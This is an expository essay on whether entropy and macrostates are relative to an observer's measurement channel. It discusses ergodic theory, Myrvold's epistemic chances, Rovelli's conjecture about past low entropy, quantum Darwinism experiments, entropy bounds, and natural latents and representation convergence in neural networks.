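If the laws of nature were random, the probabilities they gave would not depend on an observer. Maudlin's example in *Three Roads to Objective Probability* is tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen whose half-life of about 4,499 days doesn't depend on whether anyone exists to measure it. In some versions of quantum mechanics, the quantum state occasionally collapses at random, and the philosopher David Albert has argued that these collapses provide all the probabilities that statistical mechanics needs, whatever state a system starts in. Myrvold finds this plausible but notes that nobody has rigorously proved it. (Such theories also imply that an isolated gas warms by about 10⁻¹⁵ degrees a year, far too little to notice.) This answer isn't available to people who, like Filan, prefer an interpretation without collapses.

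Frequencies don't depend on beliefs either. Gibbs thought of probabilities as proportions in a large collection of similarly prepared systems, but those proportions depend on which systems are included. De Canson points out that if the collection contains just one spin of a roulette wheel, the speed of that spin has probability 1, and the smoothness assumption fails. Myrvold objects that frequencies can't define probability in any case. The law of large numbers guarantees only that the frequency will approach the probability with probability 1, so the definition would already rely on probability. Frequencies are still good evidence for probabilities, however, and the collection can be chosen based on the physical set-up, for example by including all the spins by one croupier.

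Ergodic theory avoids choosing a collection by following one system over time. A system is ergodic if the starting points that never reach a given region of non-zero volume have zero volume in total. Almost every trajectory then divides its time among regions in proportion to their volume. This leaves an observer with very little to decide, beyond accepting that sets with zero volume have zero probability. (In the doubling example, 1/7 belongs to such a set. Readings from it are 1 only a third of the time.)

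The fraction of time is often not the probability someone needs. The toy gas with random hopping spends 1/16 of its time in each microstate in the long run, but anyone who knows whether it started with an odd or even number of particles on the left can rule out half of the microstates at any tick. Mathematicians also find it very hard to prove that even simple systems are ergodic, and they have proved that some are not.

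Another problem is that the theorem concerns an average over infinite time, while real measurements are finite. Some physicists reply that a measurement lasts so long on a molecular scale that its result is effectively the infinite-time average. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar answered that instruments would then show only equilibrium values, but a thermometer can track a cup of coffee as it cools.

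Proponents of typicality claim only that nearly all the microstates in a macrostate behave in the usual way. Sheldon Goldstein, whom Myrvold quotes, argues that a gas out of equilibrium will approach it reasonably quickly unless its dynamics or its microstate is "ridiculously special". People who disagree about exact probabilities can accept this if they agree about which sets of microstates are tiny. For example, under both of the densities 2x and 2 − 2x, a long series of readings is overwhelmingly likely to contain about as many 1s as 0s. But typicality alone doesn't determine whether the first reading is 1 with probability 0.75 or 0.25, and calculating mutual information requires such probabilities.

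Myrvold also objects that Goldstein's reasoning works just as well backwards in time, so it gives the same false account of a half-melted ice cube's past that Parker discussed. We see systems far from equilibrium everywhere, so the small volume of such states isn't enough to make them improbable.

### Myrvold's epistemic chances

Myrvold (2021), in *Beyond Chance and Credence*, accepts beliefs as the starting point and relies on the dynamics to make the differences between them unimportant. Myrvold defines epistemic chance for a set of statements about a later time. A statement in the set has an epistemic chance of λ if every belief about the initial state that a reasonable person could have, carried forward by the dynamics, gives the statement a probability within a tolerance ε of λ.

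In the doubling example, suppose reasonable people's densities never change by more than 2 per unit of x, and the tolerance is 0.001. From the ninth reading on, "the reading is 1" has an epistemic chance of 1/2. It has none for the first eight readings, because reasonable people can still disagree too much about them.

Myrvold's probabilities therefore depend on a channel as well as on beliefs. Robertson and Franklin explain that if the dynamics are invertible, as in ordinary mechanics, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any statement about the microstate never changes. Only disagreements about feasible measurements fade, so the method works because instruments are limited. Someone with an instrument that could detect every detail would find no convergence.

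Epistemic chances also differ from ordinary beliefs in that people can be wrong about them. Someone who doesn't know whether a roulette wheel is biased can't find out by introspection, but can test it by spinning the wheel. Myrvold similarly argues that the probabilities in Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum theory, can't be mere beliefs, because experiments can test hypotheses about their values.

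Gallow's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* likewise starts from reasonable beliefs. Robertson and Franklin prefer to call the results "objectified credences", since a credence is a degree of belief. They also complain that Myrvold explains why we should expect milk to mix with coffee, but not why it does mix. The same complaint applied to Parker's defence of Jaynes.

A supporter of the channel-relative view can avoid this by treating smoothness as a fact about how systems get prepared. A croupier spins the wheel at a range of speeds, and if the spread of speeds is smooth, red and black will come up about equally often, whatever anyone believes. Philosophers such as Michael Strevens and Marshall Abrams already use actual frequencies as the input to the method. Myrvold compares attempts to remove beliefs altogether to making "soup from a stone". The method does need probabilities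 as input, but they don't have to be beliefs.

The spin echo is good evidence for treating smoothness as a physical assumption, because hidden correlations between the spins and the field make that assumption false in this case. Someone who didn't know how the experimenters had prepared the sample could reasonably assume a smooth distribution, but they would wrongly predict no echo.

This answer works for anything that people or natural processes prepare repeatedly, such as gases, roulette wheels and samples in a magnet. It doesn't work for the universe as a whole, which started only once, so there are no frequencies to show whether its initial conditions were "generic".

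## Whether physics favours some channels over others

Whether the universe began in a generic state may depend on the channel as well as on the probabilities, because a microstate can be ordinary when described by one set of variables and extremely unusual when described by another. If every conceivable coupling counts as a channel, almost any grouping of microstates is a set of macrostates for some channel, and a critic could fairly object that this permits too much.

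*Spontaneous irreversibility and objective thermalization in stochastic modifications of quantum theory* (2025) considers the extreme case of an agent who treats the whole phase space as a single cell. This agent could say that any system is in equilibrium, because their one reading never changes, but agents with finer instruments would disagree. The paper concludes that thermodynamics based on coarse-graining is partly about what agents don't know. On the channel-relative view, it is about what agents are coupled to, but they would still disagree about which systems are in equilibrium.

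### Balls in a box

Rovelli uses a more troubling example to support a theory about time. He introduced the example in *Why do we remember the past and not the future?* (2014) and developed it a year later.

Suppose 100 distinguishable balls bounce around a box, and we call the 50 that start in the right half yellow. A small ball that is attracted only to the yellow balls responds to their average position. If we record only whether each ball is on the left or the right, there is one way for all 50 yellow balls to be on the right, but there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ ways for them to be spread evenly, with 25 on each side. The entropy relative to the small ball therefore rises as the yellow balls spread out.

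We can also label as red the balls that are in the left half at the end of the same motion. Some balls are both yellow and red. The red balls start evenly spread and finish together on the left, so the entropy falls relative to a small ball attracted only to them.

| Coupling | Entropy at the start (bits) | Entropy at the end (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| To the average position of the yellow balls | 0 | 46.8 |
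| To the average position of the red balls | 46.8 | 0 |

The table leaves out the 50 balls that each coupling ignores, since they add the same amount at both times. Almost any motion would work, as long as we choose the balls after seeing where they go.

Rovelli's box contains a small ball for every subset of the large ones, or about 10³⁰ small balls here. Around 10¹⁵ of them are attracted only to balls that start on the right, so some coupling always gives a low initial entropy. But if we fix a set of 50 balls in advance, the chance that they are exactly the 50 on the right is about 1 in 10²⁹. The example therefore depends on an enormous range of available couplings.

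### Rovelli's conjecture about the past

The statistical argument that ice will melt also implies, falsely, that half-melted ice was more melted earlier. The usual remedy is to assume that the universe began with very low entropy, which the philosopher David Albert calls the Past Hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time*, some people find it incredible that such an improbable beginning explains the behaviour of every cup of coffee, while others treat the hypothesis as a law that needs no further explanation.

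Rovelli suggests that the universe may not have begun in a special state. He conjectures that any sufficiently complex system contains some subsystem coupled to the rest through variables whose entropy rises in one direction of time. We could belong to such a subsystem. The low entropy of the past would then be real but due to how we are coupled to the rest of the universe, much as the stars' nightly rotation is due to the Earth's spin.

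Rovelli argues that we belong to such an unusual subsystem because life, memory and the growth of knowledge all need rising entropy, so creatures like us could not exist anywhere else. For example, the Earth sends back into space about as much energy as it receives from the Sun, but at lower frequencies. Rovelli (2024), in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, says it emits twenty photons for each one it receives. More photons means more entropy, provided we describe the light by its energy and frequency. Living things respond to those two variables and not to the exact phase of each wave.

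But so does a bare rock on the Moon, which absorbs sunlight and gives off infrared in much the same way. The variables in Rovelli's best example aren't unique to living things, so it's harder to believe that they explain why living things see an arrow of time.

### Wald, Albert and Hartle

Physicist Robert Wald objected that entropy defined by such a coupling should reach its maximum on roughly the timescale of molecular motion, and then only fluctuate. Rovelli replied that reaching equilibrium can take far longer than that, and in our universe takes much longer than the time since the Big Bang. This shows that a slow rise is possible, but not that the conjecture would produce one. The yellow balls, for example, spread out after crossing the box a few times. Rovelli needs variables that both start with unusual values and change slowly, and there may be none for a generic microstate.

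Albert pointed out that real interactions are not as arbitrary as the small balls' attractions, because nature has only a few fundamental forces. Rovelli answered that a few forces can allow countless channels. Our eyes use only electromagnetism, yet they pick out three variables from an unlimited number of possible waveforms, and a radio can tune to one narrow band.

This works for light and radio waves, because waves of different frequencies act differently on a receiver. It doesn't work nearly as well for a gas, because the balls that start on the right have nothing else in common, so no ordinary force could attract something to them alone. Rovelli also stipulates that the balls are distinguishable, whereas quantum mechanics treats molecules of the same kind in the same state as identical. A force can act on oxygen and not on nitrogen, but it can't act on fifty particular oxygen molecules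 wherever they go and not on the others. If a gas contains three kinds of molecule, there are only 8 subsets that a force distinguishing only between kinds could act on, however many molecules there are.

The physicist Jim Hartle raised a related worry that our interactions pick out averages of conserved quantities, such as energy, over regions of space and time, and that these may not be varied enough for the conjecture. Rovelli replied that such averages carry a huge amount of information, as anyone can tell by looking around, and that in quantum gravity the regions may emerge from something deeper. But however much information these averages can carry, in a gas at equilibrium every ordinary region that holds many molecules has almost exactly the expected density and energy. A device coupled to a few of these averages would therefore find high entropy at the start and at the end.

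The quantum version of the conjecture shows the same weakness even more clearly. Rovelli shows that any system in a pure quantum state can be divided into two parts with zero entanglement entropy between them. He chooses the division to fit the state, and his proof doesn't require the two parts to have locations or resemble physical objects.

### The size of the universe as a macroscopic variable

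The later paper *Where was past low-entropy?* (Rovelli, 2019) makes the conjecture more concrete by tracing most of the universe's early low entropy to the scale factor, the variable that describes how far space has expanded. Rovelli compares the scale factor to a piston on a spring. The gas behind the piston can be in equilibrium by itself while the piston is far from its resting place, and the gas heats up as the piston's oscillations die away. Similarly, matter in the early universe was in equilibrium, but space was expanding too fast for it to stay there. Much of the hydrogen never had time to fuse into helium, and stars have been burning it ever since.

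A single variable far from its usual value isn't remarkable in itself. Among a million independent, normally distributed variables, about 63 will be more than four standard deviations from their averages at any moment. Rovelli argues that the scale factor's unusual value amounts to low entropy only because we treat the scale factor as macroscopic. The scale factor is either objectively special or special because of how our part of the universe interacts with the rest. Rovelli calls the second possibility speculative.

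The first seems more likely. The expansion affected matter everywhere, and the hydrogen it left behind burns in stars that no creature has ever seen. If nearly every physical system responds to a variable, directly or indirectly, its importance can't be due to a peculiarity of ours.

Rovelli and Vidotto (2018), in *Pre-big-bang black-hole remnants and past low entropy*, admit that the original proposal didn't explain what was special about our subsystem. They suggest that dark matter might consist of remnants of black holes that formed before the Big Bang. Less than one part in 10⁵² of the early universe's volume would then have been outside these remnants, so our position outside them would be extremely unusual. But they haven't worked out how being outside would determine a coarse-graining, or why the entropy relative to that coarse-graining would have been low. The scenario also conflicts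 with the common view that the early universe had low entropy because space was smooth, since the remnants would have made space highly crumpled. Rovelli's 2019 paper, however, treats that smoothness as a minor factor.

*Time's Arrow and Simultaneity* (2022) challenges another part of the proposal by denying that time's arrow originates in the growth of entropy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that attempts to avoid both special boundary conditions and time-asymmetric laws tend to rely on one of them after all. Rovelli's box seems to fit this pattern. For any one small ball, it is a special initial condition that the balls attracting it are the ones that start on the right. Such a match is inevitable only if there is a small ball for every subset, and Albert's objection gives good reason to doubt that nature provides so many.

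The physicist Sean Carroll had already defended the more common view in *The Arrow of Time* (2009), calling the fine-tuning of the early universe "perfectly objective, given a sensible macroscopic coarse-graining". But it is hard to say what makes a coarse-graining sensible without just listing the variables physicists already use.

### Forces, locality and conservation

Locality is the most obvious restriction. A device responds to what reaches it, and signals travel along continuous paths through space. Suppose 100 balls sit in a row and a device can touch only an unbroken run of them. There are 5,050 such runs, compared with about 10³⁰ subsets of the balls. Locality therefore rules out nearly all of the couplings in Rovelli's box as direct interactions for any device, whatever its owner believes or wants.

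A device with many sensors could locate every ball and then calculate the average position of any subset, or whether the number of balls on the left is even. But it would need a sensor near each ball, and its output would depend on how someone had wired it. Locality makes such channels rare and hard to build, but not impossible.

Conservation laws also help because local averages of conserved quantities change slowly, so a device can still use a reading some time after taking it. Some conserved quantities also act at a distance. The total charge inside a closed box affects the electric field outside, and the total mass affects the gravitational field, whereas no known force depends on whether the number of molecules is even.

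Conservation doesn't rule out arbitrary labels, though. If the yellow balls were painted with permanent paint, their number would be conserved, and their density would change about as slowly as the density of all the balls. In practice, real molecules have too few permanent differences to support most such labels.

These restrictions are part of the laws of nature, so they bring the position somewhat closer to the intrinsic view. But they still allow one device to respond to a gas's total pressure and another to respond only to its oxygen.

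### How the environment copies some variables

Quantum mechanics offers a more detailed account of why certain variables are available to so many observers. A qubit is a quantum system with two distinguishable states, 0 and 1. It can also be in a superposition of the two, which differs from simply being in one or the other because the two parts can interfere. Interaction with the surroundings suppresses this interference, a process called decoherence. In a simple model it works like this:

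1. The qubit starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and a photon bounces off it. The collision leaves the states 0 and 1 unchanged but puts the photon in a slightly different state for each.
2. The photon and the qubit are now entangled. The interference that someone could detect by measuring the qubit alone shrinks by a factor that depends on how similar the two photon states are. If the factor is 0.9, then 35% of the interference remains after 10 photons and 0.003% after 100.
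3. The qubit now behaves, for anyone without access to the photons, like a coin that has landed out of sight. The states 0 and 1 survive further collisions, while superpositions of them do not. Physicists call the survivors pointer states.
4. Each photon carries away a faint record of the pointer state. With the best possible measurement, someone with one photon can identify the state correctly 72% of the time. Ten photons raise this to 97%, and twenty to 99.6%.

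A thousand photons could therefore supply 50 observers with 20 each, and the observers would almost always agree without having to measure the qubit directly. The physicist Wojciech Zurek calls this proliferation of records quantum Darwinism. *Decoherence challenges in Nanoscience* (2025) explains the name by describing pointer states as the "fittest", because they survive the environment's influence and leave many copies.

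The environment copies only some of the information about the qubit. Information about the interference is spread across the qubit and all the photons together, so someone who misses even a modest share of the photons can recover almost none of it.

Physicists test for this pattern with the quantum version of mutual information,

I(S:F) = H(S) + H(F) − H(S,F),

where S is the system, F is a fragment of its environment and H is von Neumann entropy. As the fragment grows, the mutual information should quickly reach H(S) and then level off, because further photons only repeat what the earlier ones revealed. It should rise again, towards 2H(S), only when the fragment includes nearly the whole environment. On the plateau, quantum discord should be close to zero. Discord is the part of the mutual information that no measurement of the fragment can extract.

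### Tests with superconducting circuits

Zhu, Salice and colleagues tested these predictions in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits* (2025). Experiments with photons and with defects in diamond in 2018 and 2019 had found only limited signs of quantum Darwinism.

In one experiment, two entangled qubits served as the system and ten others as its environment. The environment qubits interacted only with the system, and the strength and direction of each interaction were partly random. The team reconstructed the system's state for each result they obtained from the environment. As the environment grew from two qubits to six and then ten, these states clustered around the two pointer states. The sum of the environment's readings also indicated which pointer state a cluster belonged to, and did so more clearly for larger fragments of the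 environment.

The other experiment measured the plateau itself, with one system qubit, four environment qubits and four more that could disturb the environment. When the interaction was close to ideal, a fragment of just one environment qubit brought the mutual information to about 1 bit, the full entropy of the system. Adding more qubits to the fragment made little difference until it contained all four, when the mutual information rose to 1.83 bits, against a theoretical 2. Discord stayed near zero until that point, and the plateau persisted under small disturbances.

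These are good tests of the mechanism, but the experimenters chose the pointer states when they designed the interactions. Different interactions would have copied a different variable. The results show that a coupling can make one variable available to many observers, not that nature prefers that variable whatever the coupling. Zhu and colleagues also state that, in general, a variable is undisturbed if it commutes with the total Hamiltonian, meaning that the combined dynamics of system and environment conserve it. In many real systems no useful variable meets this condition exactly, and the pointer states are only approximate.

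Larger and less tidy environments would be a harder test. *Functional Information in Quantum Darwinism* (2025) proposes experiments with scattered photons, trapped ions and diamond defects, as well as superconducting circuits with deliberately unequal couplings. *Quantum Darwinism and the quality of Petz recovery* (2026) notes that the theory is easiest to test when all parts of the environment interact with the system in the same way, because the plateau then doesn't depend on which parts an observer holds. In general it could, so two observers with fragments of the same size might not be equally well informed.

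Theorists also disagree about whether the plateau is the right criterion. *Decoherence challenges in Nanoscience* calls quantum Darwinism sufficient but not necessary for objectivity. Yet it warns that leftover discord can prevent an observer from reading a fragment perfectly, which suggests that a plateau alone isn't quite sufficient. *Demystifying Objectivity with Operator Algebra Quantum Error Correction* (2026) argues that existing criteria capture only part of objectivity. It proposes asking instead which information about the system someone could recover from separate parts of the environment, with the mathematics used to protect quantum computers from errors.

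Decoherence is limited as an account of macrostates mainly because it favours a type of variable, not a level of detail. Light scattering from dust records each grain's position, which is far more detailed than the total amount of dust in the room. Redundancy is a better guide to macrostates, because every patch of a container's wall carries some evidence of the temperature of the gas inside, while only a few photons and collisions carry evidence about a particular molecule, and that evidence soon goes out of date. This resembles Wentworth's idea that abstractions are the information that survives a long series of interactions, though here many observers can read the information nearby.

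The environment is still a second system, so variables selected this way are not strictly intrinsic. But nearly everything on Earth shares the same light and air. Someone who sees a tree and someone who photographs it use different photons from the same source, and neither chose which of the tree's properties those photons would record.

### A limit that holds for every observer

Another approach is to look for something that all channels have in common. In the toy gas, different instruments give different entropies, but none can exceed 4 bits, because there are only 16 microstates. The agent who puts the whole phase space in one cell gets exactly 4 bits. The maximum over all channels is therefore a fact about the gas, even though each entropy is relative to a channel.

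Physicists have used this reasoning in the study of gravity. The covariant entropy bound, proposed by Raphael Bousso, concerns light rays that leave a surface at right angles and don't spread apart. The entropy that these rays cross is at most

S ≤ A/4Għ,

where A is the area of the surface, G is the gravitational constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and the units make the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant equal to 1. If the contents of a sphere aren't changing, the same limit applies to the entropy inside it.

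In *Proof of Classical Versions of the Bousso Entropy Bound*, Flanagan, Marolf and Wald explain how a fundamental law could limit entropy even though entropy depends on coarse-graining. They say the number of degrees of freedom should limit the entropy "irrespective of choice of coarse-graining". If so, a bound that holds for every observer reflects how much there is to know about the system itself.

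In *Are Entropy Bounds Epistemic?*, Adlam (2023) replies that a restriction shared by all observers would explain the bound equally well. Adlam imagines an opaque sphere covered with n small lights. Once a second, each light shows whether a detector inside has received a signal. Someone who knew nothing else about the sphere would probably describe its contents with n bits or fewer, however complicated those contents were. Similarly, the bound might measure how much information can pass through a surface rather than how much is behind it.

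Adlam acknowledges that a clever observer could learn more by studying the lights over time. If earlier patterns helped to predict later ones, there might be hidden variables inside, as there were on the ring of six positions. But the observer could instead conclude that the sphere's laws themselves depend on earlier patterns.

Evidence from gravity seems to favour the view that the bound describes the system. Matter with more entropy generally has more energy, and energy bends light rays towards one another, so they meet before they cross more entropy than the bound allows. Anyone who attributes the bound to observers' limits has to explain why gravity prevents violations of it. Adlam considers whether gravity is itself partly a consequence of those limits, but doesn't endorse either view. Adlam stresses that even an "epistemic" bound could be objective, because it would describe what certain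 physical systems can learn about others.

The dispute hardly matters for ordinary macrostates. The bound for a sphere that holds a litre of air is about 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits, while the air's microstate takes roughly 10²⁴ bits to specify. The bound is therefore about 10⁴⁴ times larger, too high to affect any realistic choice of variables. It could give the number of microstates, but it would not determine how to group them.

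### Which channels survive

The criteria are easier to compare when applied to particular variables of a real gas.

| Variable | Can a simple local device respond to it? | Does the environment carry many records of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Density in the left half | Yes | Yes |
| Position of one tagged molecule | Yes, if the tag is a physical difference | Few, and they soon go out of date |
| Whether the number on the left is even | No, it would have to count every molecule | Practically none |
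| Average position of the identical molecules that started on the right | No, nothing marks them out | Practically none |

Locality and the identity of molecules do the most to answer the objection that the position permits too much. They rule out the last variable in the table and most of the freedom that Rovelli's conjecture depends on. They also rule out the even-or-odd variable, which ranked above everything a physicist would measure when judged by predictive efficiency. Conservation mainly favours variables that stay useful for longer. Redundancy explains why so many systems can read the density and so few can follow the tagged molecule. But it relies on a shared environment, so it makes a channel common rather than intrinsic. The entropy bound rules out none of the variables in the table.

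Physics can explain why an ordinary piston and a pair of pistons that separates oxygen from nitrogen are both reasonable channels, and why Rovelli's yellow-ball coupling is not, but these considerations do not decide between the first two. Both are local devices, both respond to conserved kinds of matter, and the walls of the box carry plenty of evidence about the pressure of each gas. The entropy of the air still depends on which device is in the cylinder.

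## Whether systems with different channels reach the same macrostates

An ordinary piston and a pair of selective pistons will always sort the microstates of air differently, because neither can change what it responds to. People can build new instruments, compare readings and revise their concepts, so they might end up with the same macrostates even if they start with different senses. The natural abstraction hypothesis, that many kinds of mind will arrive at the same summaries of the world, depends on something like this being true.

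### Colour cameras and invisible light

In their conversation about the single particle, Soto and Wentworth agreed that agents with different senses may have different natural abstractions.

Alfred Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, describes two systems that have the same goals and the same freedom to explore. One has a colour camera, and the other has a black-and-white camera that is otherwise identical. If only the first develops a concept of blue, the difference in cameras is the cause. Harwood suspects that for any abstraction, someone could build a system that fails to form it just by giving the system different sensors. If he is right, systems that share abstractions do so mostly because they are alike, not because the world divides up in one particular way.

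Wentworth answered in the comments that systems don't need similar sensors to converge on the same abstractions. But he expects that the more their sensors differ, the more capable the systems must be before they converge. His evidence is that humans can't see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, yet all of these became useful abstractions as human capabilities grew.

The two statements are consistent if the first is about agents with a fixed set of senses and the second is about agents that can add to theirs. Soto suggested this reading in the same conversation, with the example of people building a thermal camera. It also fits William Herschel's discovery of infrared in 1800, when he held a thermometer just beyond the red end of a spectrum and could measure what he couldn't see.

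But a thermometer placed in a spectrum is a new measurement channel. On this reading, capable agents converge because they acquire the same channels, as the channel-relative view would predict. The system with the black-and-white camera could learn about blue by holding blue glass in front of its lens and noting which objects stay bright. Without the glass, it could not learn about blue however intelligent it was, unless colour affected something else it could see.

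Wentworth also makes a stronger claim in his reply to Harwood, that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions and that less capable agents use only some of them. This is harder to reconcile with what he told Soto. A summary has to summarize some set of observations, and he doesn't specify which observations define the environment's full set of abstractions. If they include every measurement that physics allows, the only complete summary of an isolated classical gas is its microstate.

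One commenter points out that deaf-blind people can follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, a method called Tadoma. The vibrations they feel are very different from sound, but the movements of the speaker's mouth and throat produce both. So two channels can lead to the same concept when a single cause has detectable effects in both.

### Two instruments with nothing in common

On the ring of six positions, where the system moves one step clockwise at each tick, two good instruments can have no overlap in what they measure. One shows whether the position is odd or even. The other shows the remainder when the position is divided by three, which is 0 at positions 0 and 3, 1 at positions 1 and 4, and 2 at positions 2 and 5.

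The second instrument's readings run 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, so they are Markovian and already causal states, like the odd-even readings. But if all six positions are equally likely, the two instruments' readings are independent. The even positions 0, 2 and 4 have remainders 0, 2 and 1, so knowing that the position is even doesn't help predict the remainder. Earlier odd-even readings don't help either, because they add no information to the present one.

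An observer with the first instrument and an observer with the second could therefore each have a complete and correct theory of everything they observe, but neither theory would cover anything the other observes. The two readings together give the exact position.

Mutual information is zero in this case, but in general it is an imperfect measure of agreement because it also counts correlations that let one reading only partly predict the other. Common information, which Peter Gács and János Körner introduced in 1973, is stricter. It is the entropy of the largest variable that can be computed with certainty from either of two readings alone.

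We find that variable by listing the pairs of readings that can occur together. If one of Alice's readings can occur with two of Bob's, the shared variable must have the same value for both of Bob's readings, so we merge them. We do the same for Alice's readings and repeat until nothing more merges. The remaining groups are the values of the shared variable. For the two ring instruments, every pair of readings can occur, so all the readings merge into one group and the common information is zero.

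| Pair of readings | Mutual information (bits) | Common information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ring: odd or even, and remainder | 0 | 0 |
| Ring: odd or even, and at position 0 or not | 0.19 | 0 |
| The same two instruments, after five readings each | 1 | 1 |
| Toy gas: counter and tag reader | 0.22 | 0 |
| Toy gas: counter and alarm | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The counter's reading gives some information about the tag reader's, and vice versa. For instance, if all four molecules are on the left, molecule a must be there. But a count of 2 is compatible with either tag reading, and any variable that can be computed from each reading separately is constant. Two people with these instruments would each have a Markovian description of the same gas but would share no macrostates.

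Common information also depends on which microstates can occur. Suppose the ring always starts at position 0 or 1, with equal probability, and both observers know this and count the ticks. Each can work out the exact position, so they share 1 bit of common information. Observers can therefore agree because of how someone prepared the system, even if they could never agree using their instruments alone.

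The strict definition is too fragile for real instruments. If two odd-even instruments each make an error once in a thousand readings, every combination of readings becomes possible. Their common information falls from 1 bit to 0, although their mutual information is still 0.98 bits. A practical version would allow a little uncertainty. Either instrument's reading leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about whether the position is odd or even, which is little enough for most purposes.

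### When a history reveals everything

The third row of the table shows that histories of readings can produce agreement where single readings don't. A theorem Floris Takens proved in 1981 suggests that this should be normal. Suppose a deterministic system has d variables that change smoothly and stay within bounds. For a typical system of this kind and a typical measurement of a single quantity, 2d + 1 successive readings are enough to determine the complete state. "Typical" means that exceptions exist but arbitrarily small changes to the system or the instrument would remove them.

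Two observers with quite different instruments would then both recover the same state, so each could work out everything the other could measure. Similarly, nearly all of the ring's noiseless instruments eventually reveal the exact position. The odd-even and remainder instruments are among the few exceptions. Two people who each picked a noiseless instrument at random would both learn the position about 94% of the time.

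Edward Lorenz's 1963 model of convection shows both the theorem's power and one of its limits. The model uses three variables to describe a fluid heated from below: x is the speed and direction of the circulation, y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking fluid, and z is how much the circulation distorts the vertical temperature profile. Someone who records only x can almost always work out the other two, because the rate at which x changes depends on y, and the rate at which y changes depends on z. But recording only z never reveals which way the fluid is turning, because changing the signs of both x and y leaves the equations the same, so a clockwise circulation and its anticlockwise mirror image produce identical histories of z.

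Such symmetries are common in practice, although mathematically they are exceptions that a small adjustment would remove. A pressure gauge, for example, responds the same way to every molecule of the same kind, and no small adjustment could change that.

Noise is another limit. In the doubling example, each binary digit of the starting number reaches the front only once, so nobody can check a reading by repeating it. If the instrument is wrong 10% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain about each digit.

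The number of variables also matters. For a litre of air, the theorem requires more than 10²³ readings, which would take nearly four million years at one per nanosecond.

Even if observers could all recover the microstate, they would agree only about the microstate, because they would have no macrostates to compare.

The theorem is more useful when a few large-scale variables obey their own equations. Lorenz's three variables, for example, are a very coarse description of an enormous number of molecules. Where such a description works well, different instruments coupled to its variables can recover the same large-scale state without recovering the microstate. This is a reason to expect agreement in many ordinary cases, even if macrostates are relative to channels. The two ring instruments don't agree because each is coupled to a different self-contained level.

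### What natural latents assume

Wentworth and Lorell approach the problem through latents, the unobserved variables an agent uses in its model to explain its observations. Suppose an agent, Alice, models two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Her latent is natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given the latent. Redundancy requires that someone could determine the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

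Their physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no information about the details of another some distance away, so temperature also mediates between them.

Suppose that Bob makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ as Alice, and that his latent also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

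- If Alice's latent is natural, X₁ and X₂ each contain it. Everything that X₁ and X₂ share has to go through Bob's latent, because otherwise they would not be independent given that latent. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's.
- If Alice has the guarantee, it must hold even when Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent, which he may do because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. The same reasoning applies to X₂, so her latent is redundant.

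A version of the result still holds with small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem guarantees that someone who knew the coin's exact bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

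Redundancy is closely related to common information, which is the entropy of the largest redundant latent. Mediation also requires this latent to account for all the information the two parts share. An exact natural latent therefore exists only when common information equals mutual information. The counter and tag reader do not meet this condition, and neither do single readings of the odd-even and position-0 instruments.

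The theorem depends on the shared predictions, which Wentworth and Lorell call "Agreement on Observables". They also assume that the agents divide those observables into the same two parts. Alice and Bob may disagree about other things they observe, but the theorem covers only latents that explain the observables they share, so it doesn't apply to the systems with different cameras.

The ring example shows that the assumption is necessary. Let X₁ be Alice's odd-even reading now and X₂ her reading at the next tick. Whether the system started at an odd or even position is a natural latent, because it can be worked out from either reading and it determines both. Bob's readings of the remainder also have a natural latent. The two latents are independent, so neither is a function of the other.

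Natural latents can still connect different channels if we take X₁ to be Alice's readings and X₂ to be Bob's. Suppose Alice has a mercury thermometer and Bob, across the room, measures the pressure of gas sealed in a rigid bulb. Each reading reveals the temperature of the air, which explains why the two rise and fall together. Any variable that explains this correlation must determine the temperature. But this works only because the air brings both instruments to nearly the same temperature, and the theorem doesn't show how often such common causes occur.

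### Networks trained on pictures and on words

Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2024 study of neural networks by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola as evidence that concepts do converge in practice. The study proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality.

A neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. One way to compare two networks is to check whether they treat the same inputs as similar. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) explains how the 2024 study did this with 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, the researchers used a vision model to find the ten most similar images, and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to the image's own caption. They then counted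 how many of those captions belonged to the ten images. Stronger language models produced more matches with vision models.

When Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with one vision model and one language model, the score was 0.135, or an average of 1.35 matching neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The score fell to 0.008 when they drew the neighbours from 15 million items instead of 1,024. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with these larger collections, so the extra items alone don't explain the drop. In a larger collection, an image's nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while its caption's nearest neighbour in the language model might be about the same make of car.

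Agreement didn't fall when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, staying at 1% of the total. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details differently. When a model wrote captions of up to 500 words for each picture, longer captions improved agreement only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Recent language models no longer show higher agreement as they score better on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, although they partly do on tests closer to predicting text.

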